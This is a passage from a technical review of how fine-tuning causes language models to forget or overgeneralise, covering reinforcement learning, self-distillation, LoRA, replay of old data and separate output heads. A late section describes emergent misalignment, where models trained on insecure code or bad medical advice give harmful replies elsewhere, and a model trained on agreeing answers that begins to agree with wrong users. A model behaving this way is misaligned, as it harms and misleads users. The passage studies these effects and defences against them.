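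The 15.3% figure may overstate the problem, because a model that has learned to write an answer does not always pick it from several options. Pletenev and colleagues asked for the answer in the form they had taught, and found that the model had learned almost everything. Even so, a team with only 50 new examples should first test the updated model on those examples, because a failure to learn them needs a different remedy from a failure to generalise.

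### Why someone else's answers move the model further

A request usually has many acceptable answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce one of them word for word. If a person or another model wrote that answer, it will contain many words that the model would rarely have chosen. The less likely the model was to choose a word, the more that word changes the weights. Some of these unlikely words carry the new behaviour, but many are just a different way of phrasing the same thing, and the loss is calculated the same way for both.

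Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the model on its own answers. In GRPO, a common form, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call such training *on-policy* because the current model generates the data.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on demonstrations. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on earlier tasks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning on demonstrations reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses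 on other tasks.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. For example, suppose a model is given an even digit and any even digit is a correct answer. The model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.2. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in proportion gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The KL divergence of this result from the original model is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. Demonstrations that always answer "8" are just as correct, but their divergence is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61.

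Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first has the lowest divergence of any way of always being correct. Under simplifying assumptions, they also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution that the model can represent.

### Does distance from the old model predict forgetting?

To test whether this distance matters, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the digit task. They trained a network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only on whether digits were odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

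This correlation could have a common cause, so they also intervened directly. They computed the set of correct digit labels closest to the original model's own answers and used it for ordinary fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning has no special protective effect in this task, and fine-tuning on well-chosen labels can prevent more forgetting.

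Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it pushes the model away from wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include. To check this, the researchers trained a version only on the model's own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the answers evidently mattered more than whether training included wrong ones.

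Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why a large change on the new task disrupts old ones, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests, so their results are little evidence of how fine-tuning affects inputs that resemble the new examples but should be handled as before.

An update that replaces old answers also has to change the model by a minimum amount. If the old model gives the new answer a probability of 0.001, any model that always gives the new answer has a divergence from the old model of at least $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9, on that input. Training on the model's own outputs can avoid unnecessary changes in wording, but it can't reduce the divergence below this minimum. Reinforcement learning may not get started, because with eight attempts per question, at least one would be right for only about 0.8% of questions.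 On the rest, all eight attempts would score equally badly, which gives GRPO no training signal. This is a realistic problem for the updates considered here, since the old parser in the voice-assistant experiment got none of the changed inputs right.

### How fresh must the model's own answers be?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Their tests of forgetting included mathematics and refusing harmful requests. They also tried fine-tuning each model on its own correct answers, collected once before training. Matching the gains from reinforcement learning this way reduced performance on other tasks much more than reinforcement learning did.

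That result is hard to explain with the theory of the closest solution. Keeping the original model's correct answers gives the smallest possible divergence, so it should have caused very little forgetting. It probably caused more because a few written answers are a poor sample of everything the model could have produced. Unlike a digit, which has ten possible labels, a question has countless possible replies, and repeated training on a few of them makes those few too probable. The sample also becomes out of date as soon as the model starts to change.

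Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, but Chen and colleagues found that generating them only at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. A KL penalty made little difference in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, so it does not explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

The result at first seems to contradict what the two directions of KL divergence suggest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the divergence averaged over the target's answers, while reinforcement learning minimises it averaged over the model's own. Fine-tuning should therefore spread probability over every good answer, while reinforcement learning may concentrate it on one and drop the rest.

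Chen and colleagues resolve this with a simple simulation in which curves represent a model's possible answers. When the model's curve had a single hump, training on the target's samples preserved slightly more of the old behaviour than training on the model's own samples. When the curve had one hump for old knowledge and another for the new task, training on the model's own samples moved the new-task hump and left the old one almost intact, while training on the target's samples took probability from the old hump to cover the new target. A large language model has many separate abilities, so it is probably more like the second case.

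How much a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task even after more passes over the data. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar trade-off for a Qwen model that learned to classify images. Ordinary fine-tuning at high learning rates improved the model's accuracy on the new images but severely reduced it on others. The model forgot little throughout when trained with GRPO instead.

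### Self-distillation

Many teams have example answers but no program that can score new ones. Self-distillation fine-tuning, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant for this case. It uses the model in two roles. The "teacher" sees the question together with an example answer and a request to respond in its own way. The "student" sees only the question. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities at each word towards the teacher's:

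$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\parallel\pi(\cdot|x,c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the example answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ is the teacher. In practice, reversing the order of the student and teacher gave better results. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

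This works only if a model given the example behaves correctly while still writing much as it did before. On a tool-use task, the original model chose the right command 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one. Adding the example produced a divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for fine-tuning on the examples directly.

The table shows accuracy on the new task, then the average over six tests of earlier abilities. "Repair" means further training after fine-tuning to move the model's answers to general prompts back towards the original model's.

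| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning with repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more than ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most one point. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the new task, and gentler settings would probably have preserved more. Self-distillation gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions about the 2025 disasters, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the figures were 98% and 80%.

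The student's own replies were essential to the method. Training on text written by the same teacher was better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the full procedure.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needed 2.5 times the computation. It also depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry task, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher, whose prompt included a text. Excluding the first few words from the loss largely fixed this. The method worked poorly for large changes, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it had not done so before.

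A later paper, *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), disputes how reliable the approach is. Wang and colleagues tested a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation, on a series of tasks. It caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the teacher passes small quirks to the student and then gets them back in stronger form. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen a version of this problem when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, which made training unstable. Both groups agree that the teacher must be stable, but Wang and colleagues are much less willing to make self-distillation the default.

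Unlike reinforcement learning, self-distillation can start replacing an old behaviour even if the student never produces the new answer, because the example gives that answer to the teacher. But the teacher may not follow an example that contradicts something well established by its earlier training, and the student would then learn little from the teacher. None of these experiments tested replacing old behaviour, since chemistry, tool use and facts about new disasters add to what a model knows.

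### Does LoRA forget less?

Many developers expect LoRA to do less damage than full fine-tuning because it trains far fewer parameters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) supports this view with a comparison of the two methods on programming and mathematics. LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities but usually learned less of the new material. This leaves open whether LoRA would still do less damage if it learned as much as full fine-tuning.

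An image-recognition test by Lamaakal and colleagues (2026) gives better evidence that LoRA does less harm to a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the model learned the changed images almost as well as with full fine-tuning, and it was nearly five points more accurate on unchanged ones.

Using LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Pletenev and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B 3,000 facts using LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible, and its MMLU score still fell by almost 10 points. When they added ten paraphrases of each fact, the drop was 24 points. Nguyen and colleagues also taught facts with LoRA, but saw a drop of only about one point. The damage under LoRA can therefore vary widely, but neither study included a matching run with full fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether that would have been worse.

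Two details of the Llama experiment may have made its fine-tuning unusually damaging. The learning rate was 0.001, which is 20 to 200 times the rates that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning in 2026. LoRA normally uses higher rates than full fine-tuning, but 0.001 is high even for LoRA. The added matrices also changed only the feed-forward layers, where Zucchet and colleagues found signs of damage to stored facts.

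The mathematics of a rank-1 change shows why a small number of trained weights can still have wide effects. The change to a weight matrix is the product of a column $b$ and a row $a$, so the output of that layer for any input $h'$ shifts by

$$\Delta W h' = b\,(a\cdot h')$$

Every input moves along the same direction, $b$, and only the distance differs. If training on ten facts makes $b$ push the model towards a particular kind of answer, it can do the same on thousands of unrelated questions. This may be partly why the model kept answering "Alençon".

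The 2025 results on divergence from Shenfeld and colleagues also suggest that LoRA will help when its limits keep the model's outputs close to the original, but not when a high learning rate or long training moves them anyway. In that study, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. Reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning both changed the weights at full rank but caused very different amounts of forgetting. A fair test would compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

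## How much old data must be replayed, and in what form?

Limiting the number of trained weights does not limit how far a model's answers can move. Replay acts on the answers themselves by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average loss on the new examples, the second is the average loss on the replayed data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. A training step that worsens the answers to old inputs now raises the total loss.

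Developers can also shuffle the replay data into the training set and use a single loss. If a share $p$ of the examples is replay, the expected loss is $(1-p)\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A share of 1% corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, and a share of 50% to a $\lambda$ of 1. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, recommend a share of 1%, whereas Marek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in several experiments, equivalent to a share of about 91%. Marek and colleagues were trying to minimise forgetting, not to find the smallest amount of replay that works.

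### Next-token prediction or a KL penalty

The replay term can take two forms. One is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which trains the model to give a high probability to each token that actually comes next in the replayed text. The other is a KL penalty computed on the replayed text.

On text that the old model generated itself, the two forms agree on average. If $\pi$ is the old model and $\theta$ the model in training, the divergence over whole texts $x$ is

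$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \parallel p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}\big[\log p_\pi(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of $\log p_\pi(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$ over texts $x$ drawn from the old model. Training cannot change $\log p_\pi(x)$, because the old model is frozen. The average of $-\log p_\theta(x)$ is the next-token loss on those texts. With enough generated text, lowering this loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

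This only holds if the text is a fair sample of what the old model would produce. Suppose a tagger gives a word an 80% probability of being a noun. Sampling its labels gives "noun" four times out of five, and a model trained on them learns the same 80% probability. If the developers keep only the most likely label each time, the new model learns that the word is always a noun. Explosion's *Pseudo-rehearsal*, an early practical guide to replaying a model's own outputs, notes this flaw in its own recipe and suggests training on the full probabilities instead. It also recommends generating the replay data with a frozen copy of the model, because a model that supplies its own targets while it is changing can settle on a trivial solution.

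The KL penalty is less noisy than next-token prediction because it uses the old model's full set of probabilities at each position instead of one sampled token. The difference is larger on text the old model didn't generate, because next-token prediction trains the model to imitate that text, while a KL penalty only trains it to keep its predictions on the text close to the old model's.

### Can the model write its own replay data?

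Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They compared replaying real pretraining data with replaying text generated by the model. With a KL penalty, both kinds of text worked about equally well and led to less forgetting than any other method tested. Next-token prediction did slightly worse. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in this test.

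Self-generated replay also stopped the forgetting in the tiny model that had lost each arithmetic task as it learned the next. Before every new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and sampled problems of the earlier kinds from it. The model then trained on these along with the new problems, and it kept its accuracy on all the earlier tasks.

Chat models are a harder case, because their later training teaches them to write replies, not the questions that prompt them. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical-trial paper or a piece of Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge.

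Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model Verilog but lowered its scores on those tests. A KL penalty almost entirely prevented this drop, whether the researchers computed it on the model's own text or on substitute data from another developer's public collection. Training on the substitute data with next-token prediction caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text in addition to the Verilog. A team that has downloaded a model without its training data should therefore be wary of mixing in someone else's data with the next-token prediction loss.

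This was the study's only experiment on a billion-parameter model, and most of the others used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. It also measured only broad abilities. Text generated from an empty prompt will rarely contain inputs that the update is meant to change, so replaying it brings back few old examples that contradict the update. But for the same reason, it will rarely contain similar inputs whose outputs should stay the same, and these need protection most.

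Developers can target replay more precisely at the abilities they want to preserve by choosing which prompts to run through the original model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* describes an update to Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, that added Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of a computer terminal. Locai Labs, which developed the update, wanted to preserve conversation, instruction-following and written reasoning, so it ran the original model on prompts of those kinds, with reasoning mode on and off. It combined these outputs with 15,000 examples from the model's original training. The replay data made up about 22% of the 116,000 training samples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were so long.

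The updated model scored 52.7% on the terminal test, up from 43.6%, and 61.3% on a Welsh test of general knowledge, up from 56%. Its scores on school mathematics and one test of instruction-following stayed the same or rose by about a point, and its score on another rose by about four points. It is hard to say how much of this is due to replay, because the developers also used LoRA with a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, and the only published comparison is with the original model.

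### How small a share is enough?

Bethune and colleagues measured small shares of replay more thoroughly than anyone else. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, e-mails, computer code and mathematics exercises. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. For each combination they tried replay shares of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. For replay they used fresh pretraining data with the ordinary next-token loss. They evaluated each model at the point in fine-tuning where its loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest.

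They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text and found that one formula fits it well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. More new data increases forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit, and a larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$. Since $B$ ranges from hundreds to thousands, even a small $p$ has a big effect.

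The table shows how much of the middle term remains at each share, calculated from the published constants.

| New text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 57% | 18% | 7% |
| Mathematics exercises | 18% | 4% | 1% |

Bethune and colleagues say that 1% replay prevents forgetting, which is true of the mathematics exercises, the text least like the pretraining data, where forgetting was severe without replay. On most of the twelve kinds of text, 1% removes about three quarters of the forgetting term in their formula. Whether the rest matters depends on model size. When the smallest model is trained on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a term of 0.62 without replay and 0.16 with 1%. The largest model forgets little even without replay, with a term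 of 0.05, which 1% reduces to 0.01.

The constant $E$, about 0.05, remains whatever share of old data is replayed. It would appear even if the model trained only on old data, because pretraining ends with a very low learning rate and raising it again undoes some of the benefit.

In a typical run with 1% replay, the model reached its best performance after seeing only about 600,000 replayed tokens, which is little text to store. With a much smaller stock, the model can overfit on long runs because it sees the same passages repeatedly. Replay at these shares hardly changed how well the models learned the new text, although they needed more steps to reach their best performance.

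The result seems relevant to an update of 1,000 examples with 200 tokens each, because the smallest fine-tuning sets are close to that size. But average loss on web text can barely change when a model loses an uncommon behaviour. Those 600,000 tokens make fewer than 600 passages of 1,024 tokens. If a behaviour occurs in one passage out of 10,000, a random sample of that size will probably not include it. A 1% share may therefore be enough to preserve general knowledge without protecting the particular inputs an update puts at risk.

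*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses 10% replay as a baseline and attributes that figure to Bethune and colleagues, who actually recommended 1% and tested at most 5%.

### When replay can't prevent forgetting

A model needs spare capacity to store new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained two models of this size on mainly English text with some Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained one got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish, and the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, only determined how much. With a strong penalty, some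 heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish.

Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them on far more data than their size requires, in some cases up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A large update may damage these models the most, even with replay. Capacity matters most when a team is adding a language or thousands of facts.

Replay can also save time. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many steps to reach the same result. When Marek and colleagues mixed replay into each batch, they could use a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner, while avoiding most of the forgetting that such a rate normally causes. The shorter run offsets at least some of the compute spent on the extra text in each batch.

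### Replay can improve the new behaviour too

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying old data during fine-tuning helped models learn the new material. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. All runs had the same total number of steps, so each replay step in fine-tuning meant one fewer step in pretraining. To make the comparison fair, they had already tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for fine-tuning without replay.

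They measure data efficiency, where a figure of 2 means that fine-tuning without replay would need twice as much new data to reach the same loss on unseen text of the new kind. The best replay share gave 1.87 for instruction-following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In a second setting, the new data came at the end of one continuous pretraining run, without restarting the learning rate. Replay helped here too, with figures of 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53 respectively.

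They tried shares of old data from 25% to 87.5%, far above the 1% that limits forgetting. Bethune and colleagues stopped at 5%, which probably explains why they saw only a slight benefit for the new text, mainly when there was little of it.

Replay helped most when the new material had been rare in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code data into the first stage of training, replay in the second stage no longer helped. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on two subjects they judged to be rare in its training data, operating websites and Basque. On website tasks, the model scored 32.86% after ordinary fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Adding general instruction data improved the score by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another collection of web tasks did. For Basque, adding general web text to 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on a reasoning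 test by up to 2%.

They are not sure why this works and offer two possible reasons. One is that the loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more time to recover. The other is that replay may reduce overfitting. In a simple linear model with 400 inputs, fitting a small, noisy set of new points gave worse predictions than guessing, and adding old points to the fit largely fixed this. A direct penalty on large weights worked even better in the linear model, but the corresponding penalty did almost nothing in the language models. The overfitting explanation therefore has some support but is not established.

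Kotha and Liang also got better results by showing some of the new data early. Early exposure and replay together raised data efficiency to 4.80 for instruction-following and 2.49 for mathematics. Feng and colleagues saw a short-term loss from early exposure instead, perhaps because they showed each item only once. Kotha and Liang repeated the new data up to 32 times, so they could use some of the repeats for early exposure.

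For a small update, replaying old data need not weaken the new behaviour as long as the old data do not contradict it, which they did not in these experiments.

### Finding the ratio by blending adapters

A team could find its best replay share by training the model once for every candidate ratio, but that is expensive. Hu and colleagues propose a cheaper search called OP-MIX. With one new dataset, it goes as follows:

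1. Train a LoRA adapter (the small added matrices) on the old data, starting from the current model.
2. Train a second adapter on the new data, from the same starting point.
3. Blend the two adapters in nine proportions, from 10% new and 90% old to 90% new and 10% old, and measure the loss of each blend on every dataset. This requires running the model but no further training.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the measurements for each dataset.
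5. Choose the proportion with the lowest average loss on the fitted curves, with a small penalty for mixtures that neglect some datasets.
6. Discard the adapters and train the model itself on old and new data mixed in that proportion.

If $\alpha$ is the weight of the new data, each blend in the third step is

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The method assumes that a blend of two adapters behaves roughly like a model trained on a mixture of the two datasets. Hu and colleagues prove that if this holds, and if LoRA resembles full training, the chosen ratio performs nearly as well as the best one. They also checked this by fully training models at many ratios. In six comparisons, the chosen ratio was typically about 3 percentage points away from the best one. The blends are good enough to predict the ratio but not to replace the final training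 run, since a model that kept the blended adapters did clearly worse.

When Hu and colleagues added a new dataset to an existing mixture, the best share of old data varied widely with the dataset. The best share was 41% for web pages about mathematics, 57% for a collection of questions and answers, and 92% for mathematical code. Over a series of such updates, OP-MIX's final loss averaged 0.9% above the best achievable, compared with 2.9% for a fixed replay share of 10%.

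In one update of a model with 150 million parameters, the loss on old data rose by 1.0% with 10% replay and fell by 1.4% with 30% replay. With OP-MIX, which set the share of old data to about 40% in this setting, it fell by 2.5%, but the loss on new data was about 1.2% higher than with 10% replay.

These shares are much larger than 1% because Hu and colleagues score a model by its average loss on all the datasets so far, so getting better at old material improves the score, as does not forgetting it. A team that only wants its model to stay as good as it was on old material can replay much less.

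They also tested OP-MIX on the tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for self-distillation, in which Qwen2.5-7B learns tool use, science and medicine one after the other. Ordinary fine-tuning with ratios chosen by OP-MIX reached an average accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for self-distillation, and used 95% less compute than self-distillation. Combining OP-MIX with self-distillation gave 61.9%. This suggests that well-chosen replay data can make up for most of the disadvantage of training on other people's answers. However, the score covers only the three tasks, so it does not measure the broader abilities that self-distillation preserved well.

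When an update replaces old behaviour, old examples that contradict the new behaviour have to be removed from both the training data and the scoring data before OP-MIX begins its search. OP-MIX scores each blend partly by its loss on the old data, so if those examples remain, a blend that brings back the old answers gets a better score, and the search will shift towards more old data.

### Can replay keep a narrow behaviour narrow?

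Besides causing forgetting, an update can spread the new behaviour to other inputs. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hateful replies to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect, and researchers now use such data to test whether they can teach a model to give bad medical advice while keeping its behaviour on everything else good.

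Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to be enough to limit how far the effects of narrow training spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules, hoping to find a model that had learned the narrow task equally well with less spread, but found no convincing example.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the spread: after fine-tuning on harmful data, the prompts closest to that data drew the most harmful replies. They tested 822 real user prompts and measured each one's distance from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because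 the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best layer, but the pattern held across many layers.

The form of the training data mattered as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote training content from advice into code, or from code into advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They argue from this that the models are generalising from their data in the ordinary way, contrary to the popular view that training switches on an evil persona. If they are right, emergent misalignment is an extreme case of the damage to nearby inputs seen in the voice-assistant experiment, and the most important data to replay are examples that resemble the new ones but that the update is not meant to affect.

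Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested how well a small amount of such data can contain the spread. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as protection. When they mixed these examples into the training data, the model learned to behave well on them but still misbehaved elsewhere. Giving the examples more weight eventually stopped the spread, but also weakened the behaviour the researchers were trying to teach. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance than any of the more elaborate methods they tried, and they report that another group had independently reached the same conclusion with the same medical data.

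The KL penalty probably works better here because each example teaches the model more. A model can memorise 300 fixed answers without changing much else. To satisfy the KL penalty, it has to reproduce the old model's probabilities for every possible token at every position in those answers, which is much harder to do by memorising.

A second experiment shows that such protection can be narrow. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In many of the training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right, so the response always agreed. The model became better at arithmetic, but it also began to agree with users who were wrong about mathematics and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting users about capitals did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers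 about common divisors, and only corrections on the same kind of problem did.

They also built a toy version that closely resembles the updates considered here. A Gemma model learned to assign one of three colours to a point on a plane, depending on an accompanying word from one of seven categories, and reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then swapped two of the colours for words about positive emotions only and fine-tuned the model on those words alone. It learned the swap, but its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero.

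Adding examples with one word from another category taught the model to treat that word as before, but hardly helped with other words. Using five words from a single category also raised its accuracy in categories missing from the training data. A few varied examples of where the new behaviour should not apply can therefore help more than many examples that use the same word.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to disagree about the KL penalty. It compares five defences, two of which supply the bad trait artificially during training so that the weights need not learn it. One method is adding a pattern of internal activity linked to evil behaviour (*persona vectors*), and the other is telling the model that it is malicious (*inoculation prompts*). The table gives the paper's overall verdicts.

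| Defence | Prevents the spread | Learns harmless new tasks | Keeps the narrow behaviour | Replies stay coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Persona vector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random ordinary examples mixed in | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected ordinary examples mixed in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

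The KL penalty stopped the spread but also blocked the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. It interfered with a harmless arithmetic task too, because that task required answers very different from the old model's. Both problems arose because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the new examples themselves, whereas Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate examples of good behaviour.

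A short calculation shows what happens in the first case. Suppose the old model gives the new answer a probability $\pi_{\text{new}}$, and training minimises the ordinary loss on that answer plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old model on the same input. With the old model first in the divergence, the lowest total loss comes at

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{new}}}{1+\lambda}$$

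If the old model almost never gave the new answer, the penalty limits that answer's probability to about $1/(1+\lambda)$, however long training lasts. This is about 50% when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 9% when $\lambda$ is 10. The penalty acts like $\lambda$ contradictory old examples for every new one. A team replacing a behaviour should therefore apply the penalty only to inputs whose answers should stay the same.

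The defence with the best results used no penalty at all. Kaczér and colleagues chose which ordinary examples to mix in by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones, none of them trained on the data in question. Each candidate example $d$ gets the score

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

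where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.6 for the misaligned ones scores about 0.6. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on them works directly against the spread. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

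The same idea could work for other updates. A team could fine-tune a trial model on the new examples alone, find the old answers it has become least likely to give, and replay those, except any that the update is supposed to change. Nobody seems to have tested this on the kind of update in the voice-assistant experiment.

Even a successful defence may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to a model's weights than narrow misalignment does, and is more stable. A KL penalty could keep the misalignment narrow, but it became general again after a little more training without the penalty.

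## Does it help to give the new behaviour its own parameters?

With filtering, replay and penalties, a single set of weights produces both the old and new answers. Training with separate heads instead splits the model at the point where the old and new examples conflict.

In the parser that Gaddy and colleagues built, the inner layers produce a list of 256 numbers, $h$, each time the decoder is about to write the next part of the tree. A final layer turns this list into a score for every possible next item. The multi-task version has two final layers and shares everything below them:

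$$z_{\text{old}} = W_{\text{old}}\,h \qquad\qquad z_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{new}}\,h$$

Every batch contains both kinds of data, and the old queries that are clearly unaffected train both final layers. After training, the developers throw away $W_{\text{old}}$.

If $\phi$ stands for the shared weights, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\phi, W_{\text{old}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\phi, W_{\text{new}})$$

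Because $W_{\text{new}}$ appears only in the second term, it never trains on an outdated label. The model can classify the construction query as a road-condition request under $W_{\text{old}}$ and as a traffic request under $W_{\text{new}}$ without raising either term.

This method should forget less than fine-tuning because the shared weights appear in both terms. With separate heads, the old queries that resemble the changed ones keep training the shared layers until the end, whereas fine-tuning leaves those queries out of its second stage. This fits the much smaller loss on nearby unchanged inputs in the main comparison.

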